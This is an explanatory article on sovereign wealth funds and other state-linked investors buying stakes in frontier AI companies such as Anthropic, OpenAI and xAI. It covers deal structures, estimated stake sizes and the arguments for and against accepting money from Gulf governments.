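# Sovereign wealth investment in frontier AI companies and the governance questions it raises

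## What state investors are and what they hold in leading AI companies

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns and runs to earn a return, serve national aims, or both. Since 2024, such funds, most of them from the Persian Gulf and Singapore, have bought shares in frontier AI companies, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several own shares in Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and has since merged into his rocket company, SpaceX, also each have several as shareholders. The French state is a shareholder in Mistral, the best-known French AI developer.

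A government that owns part of a leading AI company raises questions that a pension fund or a bank does not. It may gain influence over a technology with military uses, or access to it, and outsiders may be unable to tell how much of the company it owns. The public record is fairly good on which funds joined which deals, but poor on how much each fund bought.

### Kinds of state investor

Some state investors manage a country's reserves. Singapore set up GIC in 1981. GIC described itself as the manager of Singapore's foreign reserves, with investments in over 40 countries, when it republished Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its May funding round. Its portfolio includes government bonds, property and private companies. Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, is by contrast a company whose only shareholder is the finance minister, and it owns its investments itself.

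Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is a savings fund that puts the country's oil and gas income aside for later generations. The central bank runs it under a mandate that limits it almost entirely to listed shares, bonds, property and renewable energy, which kept it out of the private rounds in which Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raised their money. The fund's exposure to frontier AI has come through large listed companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which train models themselves or own parts of the companies that do.

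Strategic funds aim to change the economy at home as well as earn a return. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Abu Dhabi's government-owned Mubadala all invest abroad partly to build up industries that will outlast oil and gas, and AI is a high priority for each of them.

The newest type is an investor that a state creates specifically to invest in technology. The main example is MGX, the most active state-linked investor in frontier AI. Abu Dhabi launched it in 2024 with Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, as founding partners. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) calls it Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, while Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* calls it a tech investment firm. The broader term "state-linked investor", which covers any investor that a government owns, funds or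 directs, fits MGX better because part of the money it manages now comes from outsiders.

These types overlap in practice. GIC has led or co-led two of Anthropic's largest funding rounds, even though it is a reserve manager, which sounds like the most cautious type.

### How a fund comes to own shares

In a private funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors it has chosen. The company and the investors agree on a value for the business, and adding the new cash to that value gives the post-money valuation. Each buyer's percentage stake is its payment divided by that valuation. In its Series F round, Anthropic sold $13 billion of shares at a post-money valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025), so the buyers together received 13/183 of the company, or about 7.1 percent.

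Each later funding round reduces the percentage held by investors who do not buy more shares, though their holdings can still gain value. For example, a fund that put $1 billion into Anthropic's February 2026 round, at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, would have owned 0.26 percent of the company. In May, Anthropic sold $65 billion of new shares at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which valued the existing shares at $900 billion. Ignoring any shares issued to staff between the rounds, the fund's stake would have fallen to about 0.25 percent, while its value would have risen to roughly $2.4 billion.

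In a secondary purchase, the fund buys existing shares from a current owner, such as an employee or early investor, and the company gets no money. Abu Dhabi first invested in Anthropic this way, buying shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX had bought a large stake in Anthropic before it collapsed in November 2022. In March 2024, the people winding up FTX asked the court to approve the sale of about two thirds of that stake for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to Mubadala. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors. In October 2025, OpenAI's staff sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to a group of investors that included MGX, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

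In a public listing, banks collect orders against an estimated price range. Once they have seen the demand, they and the company set a single price, and the banks divide the shares among those who ordered. From the next morning, anyone can buy or sell shares on the exchange. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, and trading began on Nasdaq on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold only about 2 percent of those shares. The rest were new and raised about $91.6 billion for the company. A fund can order shares from the banks before trading begins or buy them on the exchange afterwards, when it doesn't need the company's consent. Funds with rules like Norway's can also invest once the company is listed.

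Alongside the offering, Anthropic privately sold $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price to seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. None of them is a state fund, although Taiwan's government owns about 6 percent of TSMC. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US law requires before a listing, such shares generally convert into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

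A fund can also end up with shares in a company it did not choose to invest in. When SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, xAI's investors received SpaceX shares in exchange for their own. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so an investor with 1 percent of xAI ended up with about 0.2 percent of the combined rocket, satellite and AI business.

### Holdings by company

Anthropic has the best-documented set of state-linked shareholders. It named GIC and QIA among the significant investors in its Series F. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led its $30 billion round in February 2026, with MGX as a co-lead and QIA and Temasek also investing. In May, Anthropic named GIC as a co-lead of its $65 billion round and listed MGX and Temasek among the other investors.

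None of these announcements included the amount any state investor put in, but the round's totals limit how large a stake one could have bought. Of the $65 billion, $15 billion came from large cloud companies under earlier commitments. The other $50 billion bought 5.2 percent of Anthropic and came from other investors, 31 of which the company named. If those 31 had split it evenly, each would have put in about $1.6 billion for 0.17 percent. The real split was surely uneven, and GIC, as a co-lead, probably took more than that. But these totals make it unlikely that any state investor bought several percent of Anthropic in that round.

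The published lists of investors are also incomplete. Anthropic did not name QIA as an investor in the May round, but Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that it took part. MGX was not on the Series F list either, but Varghese writes that it already held a stake in Anthropic before it co-led the February round. A fund's absence from an announcement is therefore weak evidence that it did not invest.

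MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round of March 2026, the largest in the company's history. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) had already accounted for $110 billion of the money in February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new cash. If those three kept to their figures, only $12 billion was left for MGX and every other investor. That would buy 1.4 percent of OpenAI at the post-money valuation of $852 billion, so MGX would have bought less than 1.4 percent in that round. Its total stake may be larger, since Varghese counts this as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, and the earlier ones came at much lower valuations.

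Later in the year, Emirati funds seemed likely to play a larger part. On October 5, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, relayed a Bloomberg report that funds from the United Arab Emirates might together invest up to $10 billion in a $30 billion round. OpenAI had set its own pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion and had no lead investor. By October 22, the Emirati investors were expected to lead the round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report cited by Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*. Stanciuc describes OpenAI as asking the funds for money, whereas Wheatley says the funds approached OpenAI first, in September.

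On November 6, investors wired OpenAI $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, with up to $9 billion more to follow, according to Bloomberg sources cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The sources did not name the investors. Given the two earlier reports, it is a fair guess that Emirati funds were among them. Even if those funds supplied the whole $11 billion, they would have bought less than 1 percent of the company.

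Several Gulf states invested in xAI. The company named MGX, QIA and the Oman Investment Authority among the investors in its $6 billion round of December 2024, and MGX and QIA invested again in the $20 billion round of January 2026. Humain, an AI company that PIF owns, put $3 billion into the January round, one of the few cases in which a state-linked investor has published its own figure. All of these holdings became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged. SpaceX has since gone public, and by November AsianInvestor's *News Hub* (2026) was reporting that PIF had concentrated its US share portfolio in it. Because much of SpaceX's business is outside AI, its shares give these investors only diluted exposure to an AI developer.

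Mistral's state shareholder is Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, which joined the company's first funding round in June 2023 and was still investing in September 2025. Abu Dhabi's MGX is linked to Mistral through a joint venture rather than a shareholding. MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral are partners in Campus AI, which plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France. Varghese notes that Mistral will have priority access to this capacity. MGX is therefore a part-owner of data centres on which Mistral will depend, which could matter as much as owning shares in the company.

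Chinese developers have state investors at several levels of government. In March 2025, Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) from investors that included a Hangzhou city fund. It then raised 500 million yuan from a state company in Zhuhai and 300 million from a development zone in Chengdu. The cities could hope for offices, jobs and local AI services in return. The national government set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, took no outside money through 2025 and relied on profits from its founder's hedge fund.

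Gulf state investors have also bought stakes in Chinese developers. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, had joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's savings fund, was a cornerstone investor in MiniMax's Hong Kong listing in January 2026, meaning it committed to buy shares before the sale opened to others. Abu Dhabi therefore holds stakes in both American and Chinese AI developers, though through different state institutions.

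In the table below, "disclosed" facts come from the company, the investor or a court filing, and "reported" facts come from the press. Only the investor's participation is public where the size is "unknown".

| Company | Date | Deal | State-linked investors | Size of their part | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2024 | Sale of FTX's shares | Mubadala, through ATIC Third International | About $500 million; present holding unknown | Disclosed in court |
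| Anthropic | September 2025 | Series F: $13 billion at $183 billion | GIC, QIA | Unknown | Disclosed by Anthropic |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion at $380 billion | GIC (lead), MGX (co-lead), QIA, Temasek | Unknown | Disclosed |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion at $965 billion | GIC (co-lead), MGX, Temasek; also QIA | Unknown | First three disclosed by Anthropic; QIA reported by Zawya |
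| Anthropic | November 2026 | Public listing at $83 a share | MGX | Unknown | Reported by Varghese, from Bloomberg |
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion at $157 billion | MGX | Unknown | Reported |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Staff share sale, about $6.6 billion at $500 billion | MGX | Unknown | Reported |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion at $852 billion | MGX (co-lead) | Unknown; probably well under $12 billion | Reported by Varghese; ceiling calculated |
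| OpenAI | November 2026 | $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, up to $9 billion more to come | Emirati funds expected, none confirmed | Unknown | Reported by Wheatley and Deutscher |
| xAI | December 2024 | $6 billion | MGX, QIA, Oman Investment Authority | Unknown | Disclosed |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | MGX, QIA, Humain (PIF) | Humain $3 billion; others unknown | Humain's figure disclosed |
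| SpaceX | From February 2026 | Share exchange with xAI, then public listing | xAI's investors; PIF and MGX as shareholders | Unknown | Reported by AsianInvestor and Varghese |
| Mistral | June 2023 to September 2025 | Several rounds | Bpifrance | Unknown | Disclosed |
| Zhipu | 2024 | Round of about $400 million | Prosperity7 (Aramco) | Unknown | Reported |
| Zhipu | March 2025 | Separate local investments | Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu state investors | Over 1 billion, 500 million and 300 million yuan | Reported |
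| MiniMax | January 2026 | Hong Kong listing | Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | Cornerstone purchase | Disclosed |

### MGX's money and its returns

MGX has joined more of these deals than any other state-linked investor. In the first half of 2026 it took part in two rounds at Anthropic and one each at OpenAI and xAI, which raised $237 billion in total. AI companies worldwide had raised $416.6 billion by the start of July, according to the Dealroom figure that Ya Libnan quotes, so these four rounds made up about 57% of AI funding so far that year. MGX's own share of the money may have been quite small, for the reasons above.

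MGX began as a vehicle for Abu Dhabi's own capital, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of the emirate's ruling family, chairs it. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, described its Fund I as the first for which the emirate had relied on outside investors. The fund closed on July 1, 2026, with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target, and had already invested in 14 companies. It attracted institutional and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to Nagraj (2026) in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*.

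MGX also invests in companies that don't develop frontier models. It and its partners own Aligned Data Centers and have committed a further $5 billion to expand it. Stanciuc notes that MGX shares a $30 billion infrastructure investment vehicle with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia. Varghese also lists stakes in Databricks, which helps businesses build AI on their own data, and Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of Google's DeepMind. Some of MGX's holdings do business with each other. Anthropic announced in May that it had agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, and MGX owns part of both companies.

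Anthropic's listing put a public market price on one of MGX's big AI stakes. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on the holding when the shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, 2026. The spokesperson credited buying across several rounds, which had kept the average entry price attractive.

Nobody has published the number of shares behind that gain, but the statement is enough to calculate a minimum. The gain is the number of shares times the difference between $97.17 and the average price MGX paid. If the shares had cost nothing, a $20 billion gain would take about 206 million of them. MGX did pay for its shares, so it must own more than that, and its stake was worth $20 billion plus whatever it had paid. For instance, if it had paid an average of a third of the closing price, it would have spent $10 billion on shares worth $30 billion.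 Before the listing, press reports put Anthropic's likely value between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion. At those values, $20 billion is between 1.3 and 2 percent of the company, and MGX's actual stake is probably somewhat larger.

*Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Jiemian (界面), ranks MGX among Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders. Although the holding is large in dollar terms, it is a small fraction of the company.

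The $20 billion also reflects a day when the shares closed 17 percent above the offer price. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026), they fell 8.5 percent on the next trading day, which would have taken at least $1.7 billion off MGX's gain. There is no comparable figure for OpenAI, which does not expect to list before 2027.

Abu Dhabi may not receive the whole gain on MGX's Anthropic shares. MGX made some of its investments before Fund I existed and others through it, and has not said which of its Anthropic shares the fund holds. Most of the profit on any shares in the fund would normally go to the fund's investors, with MGX keeping a fee and a cut of the profit. The beneficial owners of MGX's stake, meaning the people and bodies who ultimately profit from it, may therefore include North American and European institutions as well as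 the government that founded the firm.

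## The case for accepting state money, and whether the companies need it

### Amodei's message to Anthropic's staff

The most detailed argument for taking Gulf money comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In July 2025 he told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published much of it. In 2024 the company had turned down Saudi money on national security grounds, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, although it let Abu Dhabi's Mubadala buy some of FTX's shares in Anthropic that year.

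Amodei started from the amount of capital available in the Middle East, which he put at "easily $100B or more", as quoted in Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. That was more than the value of Anthropic itself, which investors had put at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so no single funding round could have absorbed it. The figure makes more sense as a measure of what the region could invest over several years, in Anthropic or in its rivals.

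Amodei wrote that access to this capital would be a very large benefit, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". This is a weaker claim than saying the company could not survive without Gulf money. His argument depends on a premise Anthropic has held since its early days, that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so it is better to have developers who worry about safety among the leaders. A reader who rejects that premise can accept everything Amodei says about money and still think Anthropic should have turned it down and fallen behind.

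Amodei's message set the conditions that any investment be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", according to TechRepublic. This means something close to a passive stake, a shareholding that would give the funds a share of the profits but no board seat, say in decisions, special access to information or other leverage over the company.

Amodei also had to explain why his company, which had lobbied against large AI computing clusters in the Gulf, would now take money from the Gulf. He argued that building clusters there and accepting investment carry different risks. Chips and data centres are part of the AI supply chain, and a government that controls them could use them to gain military dominance or put pressure on democracies. A shareholder has a claim on profits, which it cannot use to train a model.

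He would have preferred a rule that bound every company. Without one, he argued, each developer gains by getting closer to Gulf governments than its competitors do, and Anthropic was at a disadvantage because others were willing to put their largest training runs in the Gulf. He thought a company could consistently support a ban on a practice, then reluctantly adopt the practice once the ban had failed and everyone else was doing it. This seems logically right, just as people can support higher taxes without volunteering to pay extra. But a company that takes the money also gains a reason to stop asking for the ban, which then loses one of its few supporters in the industry.

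Amodei acknowledged in the message that taking the money would "enrich dictators", The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports, and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought it very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He also conceded that the prospect of investment in later rounds would give the funds some soft power over Anthropic, and that the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions. He planned to find out how much the company could raise on its own terms, which he guessed was still many billions, and to refuse if the funds asked for more than those terms allowed.

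This last admission creates a problem for the rest of the argument. A "purely financial" contract limits what the investor can demand today, but the company may still want to please the investor in the hope of getting more money next year. That hope is strongest in a company that will soon need more cash and has few other places to get it. So the stronger the case that a company needs the money, the less a reader should trust it to hold its limits. If Anthropic could easily raise the money elsewhere, it could refuse a demand from Abu Dhabi without losing much, but it would also have had less reason to seek money there.

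### Why the funds want to buy

Some of the funds' reasons for investing are the same as any investor's. Oil states want assets that will still earn money when oil no longer does, and a fund with no monthly pensions to pay can hold unlisted shares for many years. The returns can be large; MGX has a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic.

Investors' long horizons help the companies less than it might seem, because shareholders in a private company normally can't ask for their money back. A patient investor is more likely to buy again in the next round, but Amodei said the hope of that further investment would give the funds soft power. MGX may also be less patient than it was, because its Fund I now holds outsiders' money, and investors in such funds usually expect it back within about ten years.

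The Gulf funds also have aims beyond returns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, because it wanted a dedicated vehicle for AI. MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. eWEEK's *OpenAI Pursues $50B Investment From Middle East* cites the consultancy Deloitte for the view that Gulf funds see AI as a "strategic asset" rather than a speculative bet. It also cites projections that AI will account for 14 percent of the UAE's GDP and 12.4 percent of Saudi Arabia's by 2030. The consultancy PwC had published the same two percentages by 2018, although eWEEK calls the projections recent, so they are better evidence of how long the Gulf has had these ambitions than of what AI will earn there.

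An investor with purely financial motives would willingly swap its AI shares for any others with the same expected return and risk. MGX would not, since its purpose is to invest in AI. GIC, which manages reserves, is much closer to a purely financial investor. A strategic investor can still sign a purely financial contract, and Amodei's conditions were about the contract. But a fund that wants more than a return has a reason to ask later for more than the contract gives it.

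### Why the US government wants them to

The America First Investment Policy, a memorandum President Trump signed in February 2025, describes investment from allies and partners as a source of American strength and promises them faster security reviews. It also says access to American assets should become easier for investors that keep their distance from China. The policy welcomes passive investment from any foreign source, defining it as a non-controlling stake with no voting or board rights and no access to non-public technology. On paper, the investment Amodei described to his staff five months later was close to one the government was already encouraging.

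The UAE promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, with AI infrastructure and semiconductors among the priorities. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion and in November raised this to almost $1 trillion. The Qatar Investment Authority said in May that it planned to invest $500 billion over a decade. Only part of this money would go to AI companies, because the pledges also cover energy, manufacturing and much else. The Emirati pledge may also be hard to meet, since it averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's GDP.

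The government also argues that accepting the money aligns Gulf states with the United States. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argued in 2025 that Gulf countries would build their AI industries with somebody's technology, and would turn to China if America pushed them away. On this view, a state that has put billions into American AI companies has a stake in America staying ahead.

The funds' behaviour only partly supports this argument. Abu Dhabi bought shares in the Chinese developer MiniMax ten months after the Emirati pledge, so owning shares in American companies evidently doesn't stop a Gulf state from buying Chinese ones. Access to American chips has had more effect. G42, one of MGX's founding partners, sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment around the time that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. American influence in that case came from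 what American companies could supply or withhold. That supports selling chips with conditions attached much more than it supports letting MGX own a percent or two of Anthropic, which gives Washington very little to withhold.

### Who paid for the leading companies

Amodei's claim about need can be roughly tested against the money raised since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, reported that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June.

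State-linked investors haven't published what they paid. They took part in three announced rounds that raised $93 billion, excluding $15 billion from cloud companies in May. If they supplied a third of that $93 billion, which is probably too high because dozens of other investors joined, their share would be $31 billion, or 22 percent of the $141 billion. Without that money, and with no one else buying the shares, Anthropic would still have had about $110 billion. This estimate excludes Mubadala's purchase of FTX's Anthropic shares because that money went to FTX's creditors.

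Cloud and chip companies were a larger source of money. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2026, when it committed up to $25 billion more: $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion as Anthropic reached certain milestones. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, inter.capital reports. Caproasia lists up to $10 billion from Nvidia and up to $5 billion from Microsoft in November 2025. Amazon ended up with 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google with 13.4 percent, before a slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). No state fund is known to hold a stake close to either size.

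The Amazon deal also shows what the alternative to state money can look like. If Amazon invests the full $33 billion, Anthropic will have promised it at least three dollars of business for every dollar of equity. A sovereign fund has no cloud service to sell, which gives a company worried about depending on its suppliers a decent reason to want some state money. Amodei could have emphasized this more.

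Anthropic then went public, and expected to keep about $117 billion after fees from the offering and the private sale alongside it. Zinner notes that $12.5 billion of this replaced money that suppliers had already promised. Google bought $10 billion of shares, and in exchange its offer of further conditional financing fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier commitment of up to $5 billion. About $104.5 billion was therefore new, which was still more than the $100 billion Amodei had seen in the whole Middle East sixteen months earlier.

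The proceeds show that public markets could supply the money, but some of it may have come from states too. MGX reportedly took part in the listing, and Anthropic has not published a list of who received shares.

Anthropic has committed to spend even more, roughly $900 billion in all, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Counts based on the October filing were lower. Mowshowitz counted about $800 billion for computing, while *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion for future leases alone. On Zinner's figures, the proceeds of the listing cover the first year's commitments with about $46 billion left over, but only 13 percent of the total. Even with the $131 billion from before the listing, the company would have cash for little more than a quarter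 of the total.

A Gulf fund could not close a gap this large. All $100 billion would cover a ninth of the commitments, and the whole of MGX's Fund I would cover about 5 percent. Most of the money will have to come from customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled during 2026, from $4.7 billion in January to March to $16.8 billion in July to September, and Williams estimates that it must reach hundreds of billions a year for the spending to pay off. Qatar's investment will make little difference either way, because Anthropic will hardly need it if revenue grows that much, and Qatar could not cover the commitments if revenue falls short.

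OpenAI, by contrast, went to the Gulf first but raised nearly all of its 2026 round elsewhere. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, met state-backed funds in Abu Dhabi about a round of at least $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). The round eventually reached $122 billion, of which Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion. MGX co-led the remaining $12 billion with Andreessen Horowitz, D.E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). If the five had split all $12 billion evenly, MGX would have supplied $2.4 billion, or 2 percent of the round.

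By the autumn OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money. It asked Emirati funds for up to $10 billion of a $30 billion round. On October 31, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) reported that OpenAI had secured $11 billion of a reduced $20 billion goal and would probably fall short of that goal at the first closing. A week later, the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* relayed reports that an Emirati group including MGX would be the largest investor, putting in several billion dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion but settled for $1.25 trillion.

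A generous upper estimate for the year is that state-linked investors supplied 17 percent of the $133 billion that OpenAI raised in its March and November rounds. This credits them with all $12 billion of the March round that the three big companies did not supply, and all $11 billion that arrived in November. Both figures are certainly or very probably too high. Yet the November money may have mattered more than its size suggests, because it came when other large investors were offering much less.

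The $10 billion was still small next to what OpenAI has promised to spend. Deutscher cites a July report of more than $665 billion in chip and data centre commitments, of which $10 billion is about 1.5 percent. It equals about ten weeks of OpenAI's revenue at the $50 billion annual rate reported for the third quarter. The money helps meet OpenAI's need for cash until it lists its shares. OpenAI has postponed the listing until 2027, citing a focus on AI safety, according to Stanciuc.

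xAI is the clearest case of a state investor supplying a substantial part of a round. Humain's $3 billion was 15 percent of the $20 billion xAI raised in January 2026, not counting what MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority added. Within months, though, xAI was part of SpaceX, which had other sources of cash. According to inter.capital, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, so three months of payments would exceed Humain's whole investment.

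All these estimates miss the money that state funds invest through venture capital firms, which buy shares under their own names. Sanabil, an investment company owned by Saudi Arabia's PIF, disclosed in 2023 that it had money with Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led OpenAI's March round with MGX. OpenAI may therefore have some Saudi money that doesn't appear on any list of its investors. The true state share is higher than the direct purchases suggest, but nobody outside the venture firms can say by how much.

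### What would have happened without it

Subtracting the state money from a company's bank balance is a crude test of need, because it assumes that nothing else would have changed. If the company had refused the money, other investors would most likely have bought the same shares at a lower price. In its May round, Anthropic raised $65 billion by selling 6.7 percent of the company. If the price had been a tenth lower without state funds, valuing the existing shares at $810 billion instead of $900 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell 7.4 percent to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders would have been slightly poorer, but Anthropic could have bought just as many chips.

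A state fund's commitment could have a larger effect if it persuades others to invest. GIC and Coatue led Anthropic's February round together, and a lead investor usually negotiates the price that the others accept. Losing a lead late in a negotiation can shrink or delay a round. But a company that had ruled out state money from the start would have looked for another lead, and Anthropic already had Coatue.

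The months after Amodei's message are harder to judge. Anthropic was much smaller then, and its September 2025 round of $13 billion included GIC and QIA. According to press reports that summer, it was seeking about $5 billion before demand pushed the figure up, which suggests that it could have raised its original target without either fund. It is unclear whether it would have grown as fast with less money. The money raised in 2025 paid for computing power, which helped to produce the models and revenue that attracted investors in 2026. Anthropic's comfortable position at its listing might therefore be partly due to the state money it took a year earlier, but a list of funding rounds can't isolate that effect.

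Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted state investment, so neither can be compared with a similar company that refused it. Google trains frontier models using profits from its other businesses, and DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund through 2025. These two cases show that a developer can get to or near the frontier without selling new shares to a sovereign fund, but not that a start-up without a rich parent could have done the same.

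OpenAI's position in late 2026 fits Amodei's argument better than Anthropic's does. Without the Emirati funds, OpenAI would probably have had to accept a smaller round, a lower valuation, an earlier listing or slower spending. Its shareholders would have disliked all four, but a company with OpenAI's revenue could probably have survived any of them. OpenAI would also have found it harder than Anthropic to refuse a request from Abu Dhabi that autumn, which is the situation Amodei had warned his own staff about.

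Amodei's worry was about keeping up with competitors. A company that turns down state money loses ground if its rivals take it, even if the company has plenty of cash. If every American company had turned it down, none would have lost ground to another by refusing. They might have built fewer data centres or sold shares more cheaply, and Gulf funds might have put more into Chinese developers, which are already open to them. The funding figures can't settle how much weight to give that last possibility, but the sums that Gulf states are known to have put into Chinese developers so far are small compared with what the American companies have raised from other investors.

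## The case against taking money from authoritarian governments

Critics give four reasons why a company may be wrong to take Gulf money even if it needs it. They argue that the profits strengthen repressive governments, and that a company cannot credibly warn about authoritarian AI while such governments own part of it. They also argue that state funds, unlike ordinary investors, carry out national strategy, and that payments between ruling families and politicians can corrupt the officials who should review the deals. All four objections apply most strongly to Abu Dhabi because of who runs its AI investments.

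### Who controls MGX and G42

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, oversees the country's national security, a savings fund of more than $1 trillion, and Abu Dhabi's main AI company and main AI investor. He is the national security adviser, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes, and chairs MGX, the investor. He is also a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and took charge of the savings fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s crypto venture, WSJ says*. The AI company he leads is G42, which Powers (2026), in *Nvidia in the Gulf*, describes as the holding company through which Abu Dhabi runs most of its AI ventures.

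Abu Dhabi has no independent parliament or press that could find out whether he keeps these jobs apart. In Norway, by contrast, parliament can question the ministers who set the fund's mandate.

The ToTok affair shows why critics worry about taking money from authoritarian governments. ToTok, a messaging app, spread quickly in the UAE in 2019, partly because the country blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype. That December the *New York Times* reported, citing American officials familiar with a classified assessment, that the Emirati government was using the app to track its users' conversations, movements and contacts. The Associated Press then found company records that listed G42, an Emirati AI company, as the app's only shareholder. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores, and one of its creators denied that it was a spying tool. An outside security researcher found no hidden malicious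 code in the app, which fits either account, because users had already agreed to share their location and contacts.

The spying claim depends on anonymous officials and unpublished intelligence. The evidence for G42's link to the app is stronger because it comes from company records.

### Profits for repressive governments

*Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic* accuses the UAE's rulers of detaining prisoners of conscience and torturing immigrant workers. In July 2024, an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison in a mass trial of government critics, many of whom had already spent a decade in prison. United Nations experts have said there are credible reports that the UAE armed the Rapid Support Forces, a militia in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. The objection is that a company that sells shares to such a government before going public helps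 pay for whatever the government does next.

This version of the argument is fairly weak, because Abu Dhabi could pay for its prisons and foreign policy even if Anthropic's shares were worth nothing. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026), a survey of 109 state funds, puts the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority's assets at $1.19 trillion, 20 percent more than in the 2024 edition. That increase of about $200 billion is ten times MGX's paper gain on Anthropic.

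Powers offers a better version of the argument, which hardly depends on the return on the shares. He argues that Gulf rulers invest in the industry that the American economy and state most depend on, and expect Washington to help keep them in power. He calls this "AI investment qua protection money", and points out that Saudi Arabia's latest Nvidia deal came after a new defence agreement with the United States. If he is right, even a stake with no votes and no board seat strengthens the regime, because it buys goodwill in Washington.

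Powers's own account of the war with Iran weakens his argument here. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Powers concludes that the United States had neither the will nor the means to protect its Gulf clients. The investments had not secured protection from missiles by then. They may still have secured political support that was easier for the United States to give, such as arms sales or silence about prisoners, but their effect is hard to separate from that of oil, military bases and decades of earlier investment.

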